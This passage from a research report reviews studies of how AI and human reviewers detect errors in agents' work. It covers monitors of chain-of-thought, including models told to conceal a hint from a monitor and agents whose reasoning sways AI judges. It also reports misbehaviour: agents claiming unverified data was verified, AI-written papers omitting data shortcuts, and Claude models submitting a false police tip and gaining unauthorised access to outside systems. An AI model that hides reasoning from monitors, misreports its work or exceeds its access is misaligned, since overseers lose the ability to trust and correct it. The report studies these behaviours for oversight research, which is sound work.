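This is because the reviewer, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, tended to reject certain kinds of case even when the run was correct. It rejected 13 of 17 correct full-price refunds, 10 of 17 correct refunds with a restocking fee, 10 of 16 correct refusals to refund an order twice, and none of the other 50 correct runs. A type of fault that occurs only when a refund is due therefore looks easier to catch than one that can occur in any kind of case.

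Mohammadi's paired measure removes this effect. If *y*ᵢ is 1 when the reviewer rejects faulty run *i* and 0 when it accepts it, and *p*ᵢ is the same for that run's parent, then over *n* pairs

Δ = (1/*n*) Σ (*y*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ).

Suppose the program plants a skipped eligibility check in each of the 17 full-price refunds. The reviewer sees the same request and reply as before, so it rejects the same 13 runs, a catch rate of 76%. Its false alarm rate on all 100 correct runs is 33%, which would suggest a discrimination of 43 points. But it also rejected 13 of the 17 parents, so Δ is zero. Ordinary discrimination can therefore mislead when the faulty and correct work come from different kinds of case. Pairing each faulty run with its parent fixes this.

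When Mohammadi showed the same model every step and told it to check each one, it rejected all 200 runs with these hidden faults and none of the 100 correct runs. This test changed both the evidence and the instructions, so another experiment varied them separately. The table gives Δ for the hidden faults.

| What the reviewer saw | Told to judge the reply | Told to check each step |
|---|---|---|
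| Request and reply | 0 | 0 |
| Every step | 69 points | 100 points |

The evidence was necessary, but the instructions affected how well the reviewer used it. When the reviewer saw every step but was asked to judge the reply, it still caught every refund that lacked an eligibility check or was for the wrong amount. But it caught only 6 of 50 runs in which the agent looked up the order a second time and never read the policy.

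The reviewer didn't always check the reply against the steps, even when it saw all of them. In 50 runs, the reply contained an invented promise, such as "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order." Δ for these runs was 18 points with the steps and 16 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In 11 of its misses, the reviewer mentioned the invented sentence and accepted it. A smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, rejected 397 of the 400 runs even though it saw every step. Both models are small by current standards, so better reviewers may avoid these failures.

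Planted faults also make the steps look more valuable than they may be in practice. Mohammadi had a model carry out 60 runs by itself and used a rule checker to find 13 faulty ones. In all 13, the agent stopped too early, which affects the reply. The reviewer that saw only the reply rejected 11 of these and 18 of the other 47, a discrimination of 46 points. The reviewer that checked every step rejected 6 of the faulty runs and 4 of the others, a discrimination of 38 points. Thirteen faulty runs are too few to rank the two reviewers, and the rule checker could not detect two of the six types of fault. Still, the advantage of showing the steps depends on how often an agent's real mistakes leave its reply unchanged.

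### AI-written research papers

A scientific paper shows much more of the work behind it than a short reply to a customer does, but it can still omit the decisive step. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) examined two systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, that carry out a machine-learning project and write the paper. In one test, the researchers randomly flipped 20% of the labels in the test data, so a method that learned the true rule should have scored about 80%. In two runs, The AI Scientist v2 reported 100%. The system had often used a small part of the data or made up its own, and its papers sometimes didn't mention this.

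The researchers then asked an AI reviewer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to look for four kinds of flaw. For each kind, it reviewed 200 projects, half of which had the flaw. It received either the paper alone or the paper with the system's logs and code.

| Flaw | Paper alone: catch / false alarm rate | Discrimination (derived) | With logs and code: catch / false alarm rate | Discrimination (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
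| Unsuitable choice of test datasets | 67% / 52% | 15 points | 87% / 42% | 45 points |
| Test data used in training | 47% / 56% | −9 points | 83% / 22% | 61 points |
| Misleading choice of metric | 42% / 44% | −2 points | 76% / 29% | 47 points |
| Only the best test results reported | 32% / 25% | 7 points | 67% / 27% | 40 points |
| Overall | 47% / 44% | 3 points | 78% / 30% | 48 points |

Overall accuracy rose from 51.4%, about the same as guessing, to 74.0%. The catch rate rose and the false alarm rate fell, so the logs and code helped the reviewer tell errors from correct work and didn't just make it more suspicious.

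Part of this improvement comes from how Luo and colleagues made the flawed projects. The two systems rarely or never trained on test data or chose metrics to mislead, so the researchers planted these flaws. For the first, they changed the code so that the training data included the test data, and edited the logs to match. If the paper stayed the same, reviewers couldn't see the flaw in it, just as they couldn't see a skipped eligibility check in an unchanged reply. Logs and code improved discrimination by 70 points for this flaw and 49 points for misleading metrics. For the other two flaws, which the systems produced more often on their own, the improvement was 30 to 33 points. That is still large, and probably a better guide to what a journal could expect.

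Readers may be unable to detect the last flaw in the table from the paper alone, even if every number in it is correct. Both systems choose which experiment to develop or report partly by its score on the test data. When the researchers reversed the test scores of five candidate experiments, The AI Scientist v2 picked the one with the worst training and validation results 49% of the time. It never picked that experiment with the original scores. A reader who sees only the chosen experiment can't tell what the alternatives were, but the logs list all five candidates.

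Luo and colleagues recommend that journals require logs and code for AI-written papers. The results support this as a way to catch more flaws, but a false alarm rate of 30% is too high for automatic rejection. A flawless paper would have to pass all four checks, and if the reviewer's mistakes on them were independent, about 77% of flawless papers would fail at least one. The mistakes are probably related, which would lower this figure, but a person would still have to follow up many false alarms. The experiment added the logs and code together, so it can't show whether a journal needs both.

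### Organising a long record

The full record of a long agent session can run to tens of thousands of words. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested whether AI reviewers do better when software organises such material first. Their benchmark, AgentMonBench, has three sets of 100 software tasks:

- In the first, the researchers removed requirements from a program's documentation, and the reviewer has to find what the code does that the documentation no longer mentions.
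- In the second, they changed five behaviours of a program in ways that its existing tests don't detect.
- The third uses records of real coding sessions, cut off just before the user objected to something the agent had decided.

The organising software groups pieces of code or log entries that belong to the same activity, links related groups, and keeps the original text. It uses no AI model. The table gives averages of the eight reviewer models' published scores, on a scale from 0 to 1.

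| Task | Raw material | Organised material |
|---|---|---|
| Find requirements missing from the documentation | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Locate the code behind the five changes | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| Describe the five changes correctly | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Cite a relevant entry from the session | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Identify the decision the user objected to | 0.42 | 0.47 |

Organising the record helped reviewers find the relevant code much more than it helped them understand what had changed. In the real sessions, it helped with the longest records, which were the hardest to use raw. Across three of the models, reviewers given the raw record cited a relevant entry in 67% of the shortest third of sessions but only 42% of the longest third. Organising the longest records raised the 42% figure by 11 points.

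In practice, detecting errors includes deciding whether there is anything to report. These scores don't measure that, because every real session contained a decision to find and every altered program contained exactly five changes, which the reviewers knew. Organised material could raise the false alarm rate as well as the catch rate.

Other ways to organise evidence did worse than the raw text. RepoGraph, an existing method that shows code as a network of linked functions, scored below raw code in most of the comparisons. When Kumar and colleagues replaced a source with a graph linking each claim to its evidence, the catch rate rose to 98%, but the reviewer raised 5.5 times as many false alarms as with the full source.

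### Reviewers that gather their own evidence

An organised record contains only what someone saved. In *VeriCUA*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a reviewer for agents that operate phones and computers, and this reviewer can inspect the device after the agent finishes. It first looks at which apps, folders and databases exist, then lists what the task requires and chooses how to check each requirement, for example by reading a file or taking a screenshot. It may decline to give a verdict if it can't settle a requirement.

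One agent had to record a single video but recorded three and reported success. Two simpler reviewers accepted the report, but VeriCUA found all three clips in the phone's storage.

In the next table, the simplest reviewer saw the task and a screenshot of the final screen. The second reviewer wrote a program to check the device's state and ran it once. Sun, Yu and colleagues use "false positive" for a failed run that the reviewer accepts. This report calls that a missed error, so the figures in the table are converted from theirs.

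| Test environment | Final screenshot: catch / false alarm rate | Generated program: catch / false alarm rate | VeriCUA: catch / false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android phone | 85% / 30% | 83% / 15% | 92% / 12% |
| Desktop computer | 72% / 25% | 74% / 22% | 86% / 29% |
| Scientific software | 75% / 40% | 78% / 28% | 95% / 40% |

VeriCUA had the highest catch rate in all three environments, but on the desktop and in the scientific software it raised at least as many false alarms as the screenshot reviewer. This is partly because it gave no verdict on 18% to 30% of runs, which count as rejections here. When it gave a verdict, it was right 89% to 95% of the time. It suits someone who is selecting successful runs to train another model and can discard some good ones, but it would be less useful to a user waiting for a finished task.

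The phone tests also compared VeriCUA with a version that could see only the screen. Both versions accepted 3 of 41 failed runs, but access to files and databases reduced the false alarm rate from 42% to 12%, because the reviewer could confirm successes it couldn't verify from the screen alone. Better evidence can therefore make a cautious reviewer more useful even when it doesn't help the reviewer catch more failures.

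When the device was no longer available and VeriCUA had only a recording, its advantage mostly disappeared. On 1,019 recorded runs with human labels, its balanced accuracy was 86.3%. The same underlying model scored 88.2% with a single look at the log and the last few screenshots, and five other models did at least as well. VeriCUA beat its own underlying model on the 284 hardest recordings, by 68.3% to 65.2%. It also used about ten times as much text per run as three simpler reviewers combined. Much of the value of an active reviewer may therefore come from gathering evidence that wasn't recorded, since repeated inspection of the same recording helped little outside the hard cases.

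### Reasoning, actions or both

Some records also include the agent's chain of thought. According to Mohammadi, Baker and colleagues found in 2025 that monitors that read a model's reasoning can far outperform those that see its actions and outputs. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that including the reasoning improved detection when an agent mentioned a hidden side task in its reasoning but its tool calls gave no sign of it. But in Ghafouri's clinical tests, reasoning provided no overall benefit beyond the tool calls and database responses. Reasoning seems to help when it contains information that the rest of the record lacks.

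Models differ in how much their reasoning reveals about the evidence they used. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, gave small open models questions with a hint, such as a user's guess at the answer, and measured how often a monitor could tell from the reasoning that the model had used the hint. For example, if the hint raises the share of correct answers from 40% to 80%, at least half of the correct answers must be due to the hint, so the monitor should flag at least half of them. If it flags 30% of them, its score is 0.3/0.5, or 60%.

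The researchers tested models that pass each piece of text through the same layers several times before producing the next word, so they can do more computation without writing it down. When the researchers told one of these models to conceal the hint, the score for monitors of its reasoning on logic questions fell from 78% with four passes to 42% with eight. Scores for monitors of its reasoning also fell in two other subjects but changed little in the remaining five. In three of those five, scores for monitors of its actions fell significantly. The researchers found no general disadvantage for such models compared with ordinary ones of similar size or depth.

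These scores are capped at 100% and don't penalize false alarms, so a monitor that flagged every answer would get a perfect score. They measure whether the reasoning reveals enough, but don't show whether a reviewer could use it to tell good work from bad. The question also matters for current systems. Wang and colleagues cite an OpenAI report that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is substantially less monitorable than that of earlier models.

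Reasoning can also mislead a reviewer that has the rest of the record, since *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that an agent's reasoning text can sway AI judges even when its actions are unchanged. A reviewer can reduce this risk by using reasoning to find possible errors but not to rule them out. If an agent writes that it skipped the eligibility check, the reviewer has good reason to investigate, but if it writes that it did the check, the reviewer should still look for the tool call. VeriCUA has a similar rule that an agent's statements can suggest where to look but can't establish that it met a requirement.

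## Errors that shared evidence does not reveal

A reviewer can carefully read all the evidence shown and still accept a wrong answer. The source may contain the mistake and mislead both the model and the reviewer. Or the fact that would refute the answer may be missing, because the model never retrieved a document, the write-up leaves out an experiment, or a summary drops a condition.

### When the source is wrong

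In the question about quarterly profit, the company made $298 million in its first nine months. Suppose a fault in the software that extracts figures from filings changes this to $352 million in the database copy of the third-quarter report. The model subtracts the wrong figure from the annual profit of $412 million and gets $60 million instead of $114 million.

A reviewer who opens the passage finds the right company, period and column heading. The figure matches the one the model used, and the subtraction is correct. The reviewer would find the same agreement if the passage contained the right figure, so it shows only that the model copied the number accurately. To notice the error, the reviewer would need other evidence, such as a table of quarterly profits that adds up to $298 million. If the model had ignored the passage and answered $114 million from memory, this reviewer would probably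 have rejected the correct answer.

In *FinVeriQA*, Rajpurohit, Phan and colleagues (2026) tested errors of this kind on questions about company filings. They multiplied the key figure in a passage containing the answer by 1.18 (as in the example above), 1.27, 0.82 or 0.73. A small open model then answered from the altered passage. One automatic check accepted an answer if its figure appeared in the altered passage, and the other looked for the figure in the original.

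| Model | Answers flagged by checking the same passage | Answers flagged by checking the original |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 21 of 60 (35%) | 46 of 60 (77%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 27 of 40 (68%) | 36 of 40 (90%) |

All of Mistral's answers were wrong. The check against the same passage missed 65% of them, and the check against the original missed 23%. The same-passage check can't flag an answer that repeats the altered figure, so the answers it flagged must have contained some other number that wasn't in the passage. It therefore caught additional errors by the model but none of the planted errors that the model copied. The 23% that passed the check against the original must have used a figure that is in the filing but doesn't answer the question.

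Asking the model the same question five times did not reveal the errors either. Its answers agreed with one another about as often with altered passages (59%) as with intact ones (55%), even though altering the passages cut the accuracy of the majority answer from 50% to zero.

The 77% is an upper limit because the researchers gave the check a passage they knew to be right, whereas a real reviewer would have to find one. The model was also weak, getting half of the questions wrong even with intact passages. With those passages, both checks left as many errors unflagged as having no check.

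A similar error, which the researchers had not planted, occurred when they asked their system how NVIDIA's revenue and margins had changed in the last quarter. It replied that revenue was $7.10 billion, up 7.6% from the quarter before. These figures came from a sample file about AMD, another chipmaker, that was still in the system. The system's validator confirmed that every number matched a calculation and that every cited passage existed, and passed the answer on the first attempt. The answer also left out margins, but the validator doesn't check for such omissions.

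### Reviewers with the same blind spot

A second reviewer helps only by catching errors that the first one misses. If each reviewer misses 20% of errors and their misses are independent, only 4% of errors (20% of 20%) get past both. If they miss exactly the same errors, 20% still get past both. Reviewers who check an answer only against the same corrupted passage miss nearly the same errors, so adding more of them helps little.

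Han (2026) gives a general formula in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*. Each error has its own probability α of getting past a reviewer. For example, α might be 2% for a wrong subtraction and nearly 100% for a wrong figure in the source. For a given error, the reviewers decide independently, so *k* of them all miss it with probability α*ᵏ*. Averaging over all errors gives, for two reviewers,

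share missed by both = *m*² + ρ*m*(1 − *m*),

where *m* is the share that each one misses and ρ is the correlation between their verdicts on wrong answers. With *m* at 20%, both miss 4% of errors if ρ is 0, 8.8% if it is 0.3, 12% if it is 0.5 and 20% if it is 1.

Ignoring correlation becomes more harmful as the number of reviewers grows. In one of Han's examples, half of all answers are wrong, each reviewer misses 30% of errors, and the system releases an answer only if every reviewer accepts it.

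| Number of reviewers | Released answers that are wrong, if misses are independent | Released answers that are wrong, if ρ is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 23% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 13.3% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 1.8% |

The errors that the first few reviewers miss are the ones the next reviewer is most likely to miss too. If some errors get past every reviewer, adding reviewers eventually stops helping. Suppose that 30% of answers are wrong, that 5% of those errors get past every reviewer, and that reviewers accept every correct answer. Then at least 2.1% of the released answers (1.5 out of every 71.5) will be wrong, however many reviewers there are.

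Adding reviewers can even make the released answers less accurate, because each reviewer also rejects some correct ones. In another of Han's examples, reviewers accept 67% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones on average. The share of released answers that are correct rises from 69% with one reviewer to 79% with five, then falls to 62% with twenty, because few correct answers get past all twenty reviewers, while some wrong answers almost always do.

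Han tested these formulas only on simulated data, but two other papers measured how much real AI judges' errors overlap. If errors have an average correlation of ρ, a panel of *k* judges is worth about *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)ρ) independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39, so its nine judges were worth about 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong together on 5.1% of items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were worth 3.51 independent ones, and changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors.

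Han recommends making reviewers less alike by varying the model family, the type of data or the source of evidence. The panel results suggest that using a different model is often not enough. Neither panel experiment tested giving members different evidence, but FinVeriQA's results suggest that this would help when the error comes from the source.

### What is missing from the answer

An omission is harder for a reviewer to catch than a wrong statement because the draft contains nothing to challenge. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on AI in legal work, gives the example of a draft that leaves out a ruling the court is bound to follow. The reviewer can find the missing ruling only by redoing the research.

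For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by changing the text and others by deleting from it. The best of 11 AI review systems and settings caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. The remaining seven were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the details of pre-registration (a public plan that researchers file before a study) and the statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged that these were missing. Without them, a reader can't rule out that the authors tried many analyses and reported only the ones that worked.

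The systems clearly caught more errors together than any did alone, so the errors they missed overlapped only partly. Pooling also produced a lot to read. The 11 sets of reviews contain 3,641 comments, or about 364 per paper, though many must be duplicates. Litvak did not measure how many comments were false alarms. Litvak also did not report how many of the 100 errors were omissions, so readers can't calculate a catch rate for omissions. The systems saw only the edited papers, and a registry entry or the original list of measures might have revealed some of the seven.

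Having the source doesn't make omissions easy to find. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) studied clinical notes that AI tools draft from recorded consultations. They removed one fact from each of 293 notes and added or altered something in 202 others. AI reviewers then judged the notes with access to the consultation transcripts.

The researchers compared the score each reviewer gave a flawed note with the score it gave the intact version. Across eight reviewer designs, the flawed note got the lower score in 79% to 94% of cases when it contained added or altered content, but in only 50% to 63% when it was missing a fact. Ties count as half, so guessing would give 50%. Reviewers that judged a single note without seeing the intact version did little better than chance at finding omissions.

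*Judging Is Not Enumerating* by Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found the same imbalance when models reviewed answer keys, the lists of answers that a grader should accept. The models reported wrong entries six to seven times as often as missing ones. Part of that gap came from false alarms. After subtracting those, the catch rate was 30 points for wrong entries and 9 for missing ones, and the 9 could be due to chance.

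It is less clear whether people have this problem. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught a quarter to a third of both omissions and factual errors. But *For the record*, a review of AI tools for clinical notes, cites simulation studies suggesting that omissions may be especially hard for clinicians to spot.

### Contradictions that agents had and ignored

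Sometimes the trace contains a fact the agent needed but didn't use. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 68 of them (72%), an earlier message or observation contradicted the error that led to the failure. In 60 of those (88%), an agent had received the contradicting material but no agent acted on it. Agents never mentioned the material in 41 of these 60 runs, and acknowledged it but carried on in the other 19. One agent assigned to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

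In 29 runs, an agent or tool flagged a deviation, but no response fully removed the mistaken belief or plan. Typically, the agents changed their next step but kept the belief that had caused the problem, so the problem came back in another form.

These figures don't show how often agents ignore contradictions in general. All 95 runs in the sample failed. Runs in which an agent noticed a contradiction and corrected the mistake would often have succeeded, and so been left out. A Claude model also did the annotation, and no person has checked its judgements about the contradicting material.

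Still, the findings suggest that a reviewer with the trace would often have enough information to reject a failed run. They would have to read more than the end, since the error typically entered about a fifth of the way through. Wang and colleagues judged that an independent reviewer who read the unused material could have caught the error in 74% of the runs. They didn't rerun the agents with such a reviewer, so this is an estimate of what was possible.

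### Finding a second source

Independent retrieval means looking up the facts again without relying on the model's copy. FinVeriQA provides the most direct evidence for it. Retrieval can take little computing time (FinVeriQA's software fetched a section of a filing in about 1.1 seconds), but it is harder to find a source that doesn't have the same fault.

Whether a source is an independent check depends on where the error arose. If the extraction software misread the filing, a reviewer can catch the error by checking the copy on the regulator's website, but not by checking a second database that uses the same software. If the company misstated its profit, its filing and its press release will show the same wrong figure, and reviewers may not learn of the error until the company restates its results.

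The benefit also depends on how often sources are wrong. Rajpurohit and colleagues altered every passage, but errors are normally much rarer. If 2% of passages contained such an error, checking against the original instead of the same passage would catch about one more wrong answer per 120 answers checked, using the rates for Mistral. That could easily be worthwhile if the lookup is automatic, but less so if a person needs ten minutes per answer.

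Searching again also does not help a reviewer who already has the right evidence but misjudges it. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), an AI fact-checker made 62 errors on claims whose supporting or refuting evidence was easy to find, and it had the complete evidence for 56 of them. Searching more did not improve its results. With larger collections of documents, the evidence was absent from the collection for 37 errors, present but not retrieved for 28, and fully retrieved for 20. A better search of the same collection could have helped with only the 28.

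### Search logs and assumption lists

The search log in a trace can show that the agent never looked for an amended filing, or that it searched only one court for contrary rulings. An empty search result is some evidence that no such document exists, but a badly worded query can also return nothing.

In the closest test, by Luo and colleagues, logs and code helped an AI reviewer spot papers that reported only the best test results. A log can also show which test datasets a system did not choose. The researchers asked The AI Scientist v2 to choose four of 20 datasets. When it could see the best known score on each dataset, 47% of its choices came from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18% when it couldn't.

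Software can easily save such a log, but reading it takes time. A reviewer also needs some idea of which searches the log should contain, because looking for missing searches without that is as difficult as looking for omissions in a clinical note.

A list of the agent's requirements and assumptions is quicker to read, but it did not help people catch more wrong answers in the controlled comparison by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues. Such a list may work better if someone writes it before the agent starts, because the agent's own account can leave out the same things as its answer. Wang and colleagues estimated, but did not test, that setting the task's requirements in advance could have caught the error in 67% of the failed runs. Someone would have to spend time writing requirements for every task.

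### Forming a view before reading the answer

A reviewer can also work out what the answer should contain before reading it. Fox and colleagues tested two versions of this method. In the first, a model listed the important facts from the transcript without seeing the note, then checked whether the note contained each one. The system flagged the note if any critical fact was missing. In the second, the reviewer had the note from the start and followed a single prompt to list the facts before checking the note for them.

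| How the AI reviewer worked | Catch rate for omissions | False alarm rate | Discrimination (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the note an overall score (best of the scored designs) | 8.3% | 6.5% | 2 points |
| Listed facts without seeing the note, then checked each | 24.6% | 2.7% | 22 points |
| Listed and checked facts within one prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% | 31 points |

The single prompt cost 4.6 cents per note but gave only a low score. The separate steps cost about ten times as much, or three times as much when several notes come from the same consultation. But they identified the missing fact, such as an allergy to the antibiotic clindamycin, so a clinician could check it quickly.

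Giving a reviewer the list of facts but still asking for one overall score produced only about a third of the improvement in telling flawed notes from intact ones. The rest came from requiring a verdict on every fact. Both versions still missed most omissions, and they almost always missed the omission when the note mentioned the removed fact somewhere else. The single prompt's cut-off score also stopped working on real notes from commercial products, so the researchers had to set a new one.

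*OmitEHR* (2026) searches a patient's record for facts that an AI-written hospital summary may have left out, and gives a human reviewer a ranked list of them. Two clinicians checked the top ten suggestions for each of 25 summaries. At least one of them confirmed 56% of the suggestions as meaningful omissions, and both confirmed 28%. In 24 of the 25 summaries, they agreed on at least one omission. A reviewer using the list would have to read ten suggestions per summary, about four of which neither clinician considered meaningful.

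Forming a view first does not protect a reviewer from a corrupted source. Someone who works out the quarterly profit independently, but from the passage that says $352 million, will also get $60 million and approve the model's answer. *VADE* (2026), a system for building test questions from professional documents, addresses this by having a second worker derive each result from the selected evidence without seeing the first worker's result. Even if the two results agree, the second worker then rechecks the premises they may share against the evidence. This takes nearly twice the work, which may be reasonable for a test question that many people will use but is hard to justify for every routine answer.

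## Evidence in everyday and professional use, and the rules that require it

People in the experiments knew they were expected to judge the AI's answers. In everyday use, people usually have something else to do when they get an AI answer, and often nobody finds out later whether it was right. Researchers can therefore learn a fair amount from field data about which sources people open, but much less about which errors they catch.

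### Links under AI search summaries

Chapekis and Lieb's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (Pew Research Center, 2025) draws on the browsing records of 900 US adults. In March 2025 they made 68,879 searches, of which 12,593 (18%) produced an AI summary, according to TechSpot's *Google's AI Overviews cut link clicks by almost 50%*. Pew found that people clicked a link inside the summary in 1% of their visits to pages with a summary. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% when there was no summary.

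These people had agreed to share their browsing but had no task to perform, so the 1% figure is probably closer to ordinary behaviour than the 26% in the online experiment with Theta. It is more than 18 months old, though, and habits may have changed. The drop from 15% to 8% is harder to interpret because Google decides which searches get a summary and may pick those that need less reading anyway.

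The 1% click rate doesn't measure how many errors people miss, because Pew didn't record whether people judged the summaries correct and didn't know which ones were wrong. Some people click because they want to read more, and others notice a mistake without clicking because they already know the subject or see a conflicting search result below the summary.

The click rate limits how many errors people can catch by opening the cited sources. If a share *e* of summaries contain an error and people open a cited source in a share *k* of visits, they open one for at most *k*/*e* of the wrong summaries, reaching that limit only if every click falls on a wrong summary. With *k* at 1% and *e* at 10%, the limit is 10%, while clicks unrelated to errors would cover only 1% of the wrong summaries. People can also miss an error after opening a source. Those who opened Theta's links rejected 37% of its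 wrong answers, and at that rate people would catch at most about 4% of the errors. But if only 1% of summaries were wrong, *k*/*e* would be 100%, and the click rate would not limit how many errors people could catch.

Not clicking can also be sensible. Someone who wants to know an actor's age loses little if the summary is wrong, so the cost-of-checking model predicts that they won't check. Pew's figures mix such searches with questions about drug doses, where not clicking would be much more worrying.

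### A risk score calculated from wrong records

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers a rare chance to study how professionals respond to wrong output when they have better evidence available. Workers at the county's child-welfare hotline decide which calls about possible abuse or neglect to "screen in", or send for investigation. From August 2016, they also saw a risk score from 1 to 20. A statistical model calculated the score from administrative records to predict whether a child would be the subject of another call or be removed from home. If the predicted risk of removal was 18 or higher, the software labelled the case a mandatory screen-in, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to screen it out.

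Some of the model's database queries wrongly returned zero, so the model could score a family with a long history as if it had none. Workers could still see the correct history in the county's data system, and they had the information from the call. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) later recalculated the scores and compared them with those shown to workers. Most were the same or close, but some were far off.

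The researchers grouped cases by the score that workers saw. Within each group, they compared cases whose score was too low, right or too high. If workers had relied only on the score, they would have screened in the same share of all three.

| Cases | Share screened in |
|---|---|
| Score of 11 to 15, which was too low | almost 60% |
| Score of 11 to 15, which was right or too high | about 30% |
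| All cases labelled mandatory | 66% |
| Cases labelled mandatory by mistake | 57% |

Workers took the score into account but evidently did not follow it blindly. After the tool was introduced, the share of cases screened in rose from 58% to 71% among those that a correct calculation would have labelled mandatory, while the overall share stayed at about 45%.

Their judgement also looks good by a later measure, which is whether a social worker opens a case for the family after an investigation. For scores of 11 to 15, social workers opened a case after more than half of the investigations where the score was too low, compared with 15% of the others.

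The results are much weaker for scores that were too high. Workers screened out 43% of the cases labelled mandatory by mistake. They screened out 34% of all cases with that label, so the figure for correct labels must be a little lower. If a fifth of the labels were mistaken, that figure would be 32%, which gives a discrimination of 11 points. Needing a supervisor's approval may have discouraged workers from rejecting the label. Below the highest scores, workers treated cases with inflated scores much like cases with correct ones.

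The comparison shows that workers used information beyond the score, but it doesn't show that they noticed the score was wrong. Calls about families with a hidden history of referrals may also be more alarming, so a worker who simply listened to the caller could screen in more of the underestimated cases without suspecting an error. The workers' good decisions also didn't necessarily reveal the underlying problem. De-Arteaga and colleagues think workers might have detected the fault if the tool had displayed its inputs, but that such a display might also have discouraged people from looking at the original records.

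Because the study has no group of workers without access to the records and doesn't report who opened them, it can't separate the effect of the evidence from that of the workers' training, the time they had or their freedom to override the score. De-Arteaga and colleagues particularly emphasize experience. These workers had learned to make the decision before the tool existed, and people hired afterwards might rely on it more. The "errors" are scores that differ from what the model should have calculated, and a correctly calculated score can still be wrong about a child.

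Even with these limits, the case is a useful contrast to the mammogram experiment, in which experienced radiologists often followed wrong suggestions. The hotline workers made real decisions about families, and their evidence reached them through a channel that the fault had not affected.

### Doctors' messages and lawyers' filings

In the study that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians missed most of the errors in AI-drafted messages to patients. Doctors need different information to catch different errors. If the draft recommends a treatment that is wrong for everyone, medical knowledge is enough. If it recommends a drug to which this patient is allergic, the draft may read perfectly well, and the doctor can find the problem only by checking the patient's record. An overall catch rate doesn't distinguish between doctors who never opened the record and doctors who opened it but missed the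 relevant line. A hospital would need to know which happened, because displaying the allergy list more prominently might help doctors who didn't open the record but probably not those who did.

It is clearer what lawyers can and can't check. According to *From Process to Evidence*, a lawyer can check a draft against a legal database to find an invented case, a misquotation or a misstated ruling. One search exposes an invented case, but the lawyer has to read the ruling to find out whether a real case supports the argument. None of these checks reveals a ruling that the draft leaves out.

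AI reviewers show a similar pattern. *From Process to Evidence* describes a 2026 test in which Patty Liu and colleagues planted errors in the citations of legal briefs. The AI tools reliably found non-existent cases and mismatched names, but not wrong page references or misrepresented content. The tool that caught the most errors found 83% of them, but it flagged more correct citations than incorrect ones.

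Lawyers do not always make even the easiest check. A public database lists more than 2,200 incidents of AI-invented material in legal cases. It can't be used to calculate a catch rate, because it omits inventions that lawyers removed before filing and those that nobody has noticed. But it does show that some people don't look up sources even when doing so is easy and the penalty for not doing so can be severe. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a federal case in Mississippi, a lawyer filed invented material even though the law firm's written policy required independent verification of AI output.

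A New York court policy that took effect in June 2026 includes a model rule that individual judges may adopt. Where a judge has adopted it, anyone filing an AI-assisted document must "carefully review" it and "independently ensure" that it contains no fabricated material, and their signature on the filing certifies the review. The rule also covers people who represent themselves, who are the least able to judge whether a real case means what the draft claims. *From Process to Evidence* argues that certification establishes only that a review took place, since nobody has measured how many errors such reviews catch.

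### Searching an AI company's own records

Some errors cause harm before anyone reviews the work. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site that collects information about unsolved murders, and the model submitted a false tip, as Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports. The police criticised the company for taking two months to tell them, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

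Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four kinds of unintended action, including submitting sensitive forms on real websites and working around restrictions on data. The company describes their real-world impact as minimal and considers them much less severe than four earlier incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests.

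Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains how the company found those four incidents. It first searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. In August, staff collecting material for METR, an independent evaluator, came across a set of transcripts that the search had missed and found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million (about 2%), which Claude reviewed. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

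The fourth incident stayed hidden for months because nobody had included the record in the search, so a better reviewer would not have helped. Finding all four known incidents again is reassuring, but four is a small sample. A search that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time if its misses were independent. The four may also have been easier to find than average, since people had already found them.

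Anthropic could conduct its search because it had kept the records. Someone reading only the models' final reports would have learned of the access only if the reports mentioned it. But the search took place after the models had acted, so it could lead to notifications and repairs but could not prevent the actions.

### The US exemption for software whose basis a professional can review

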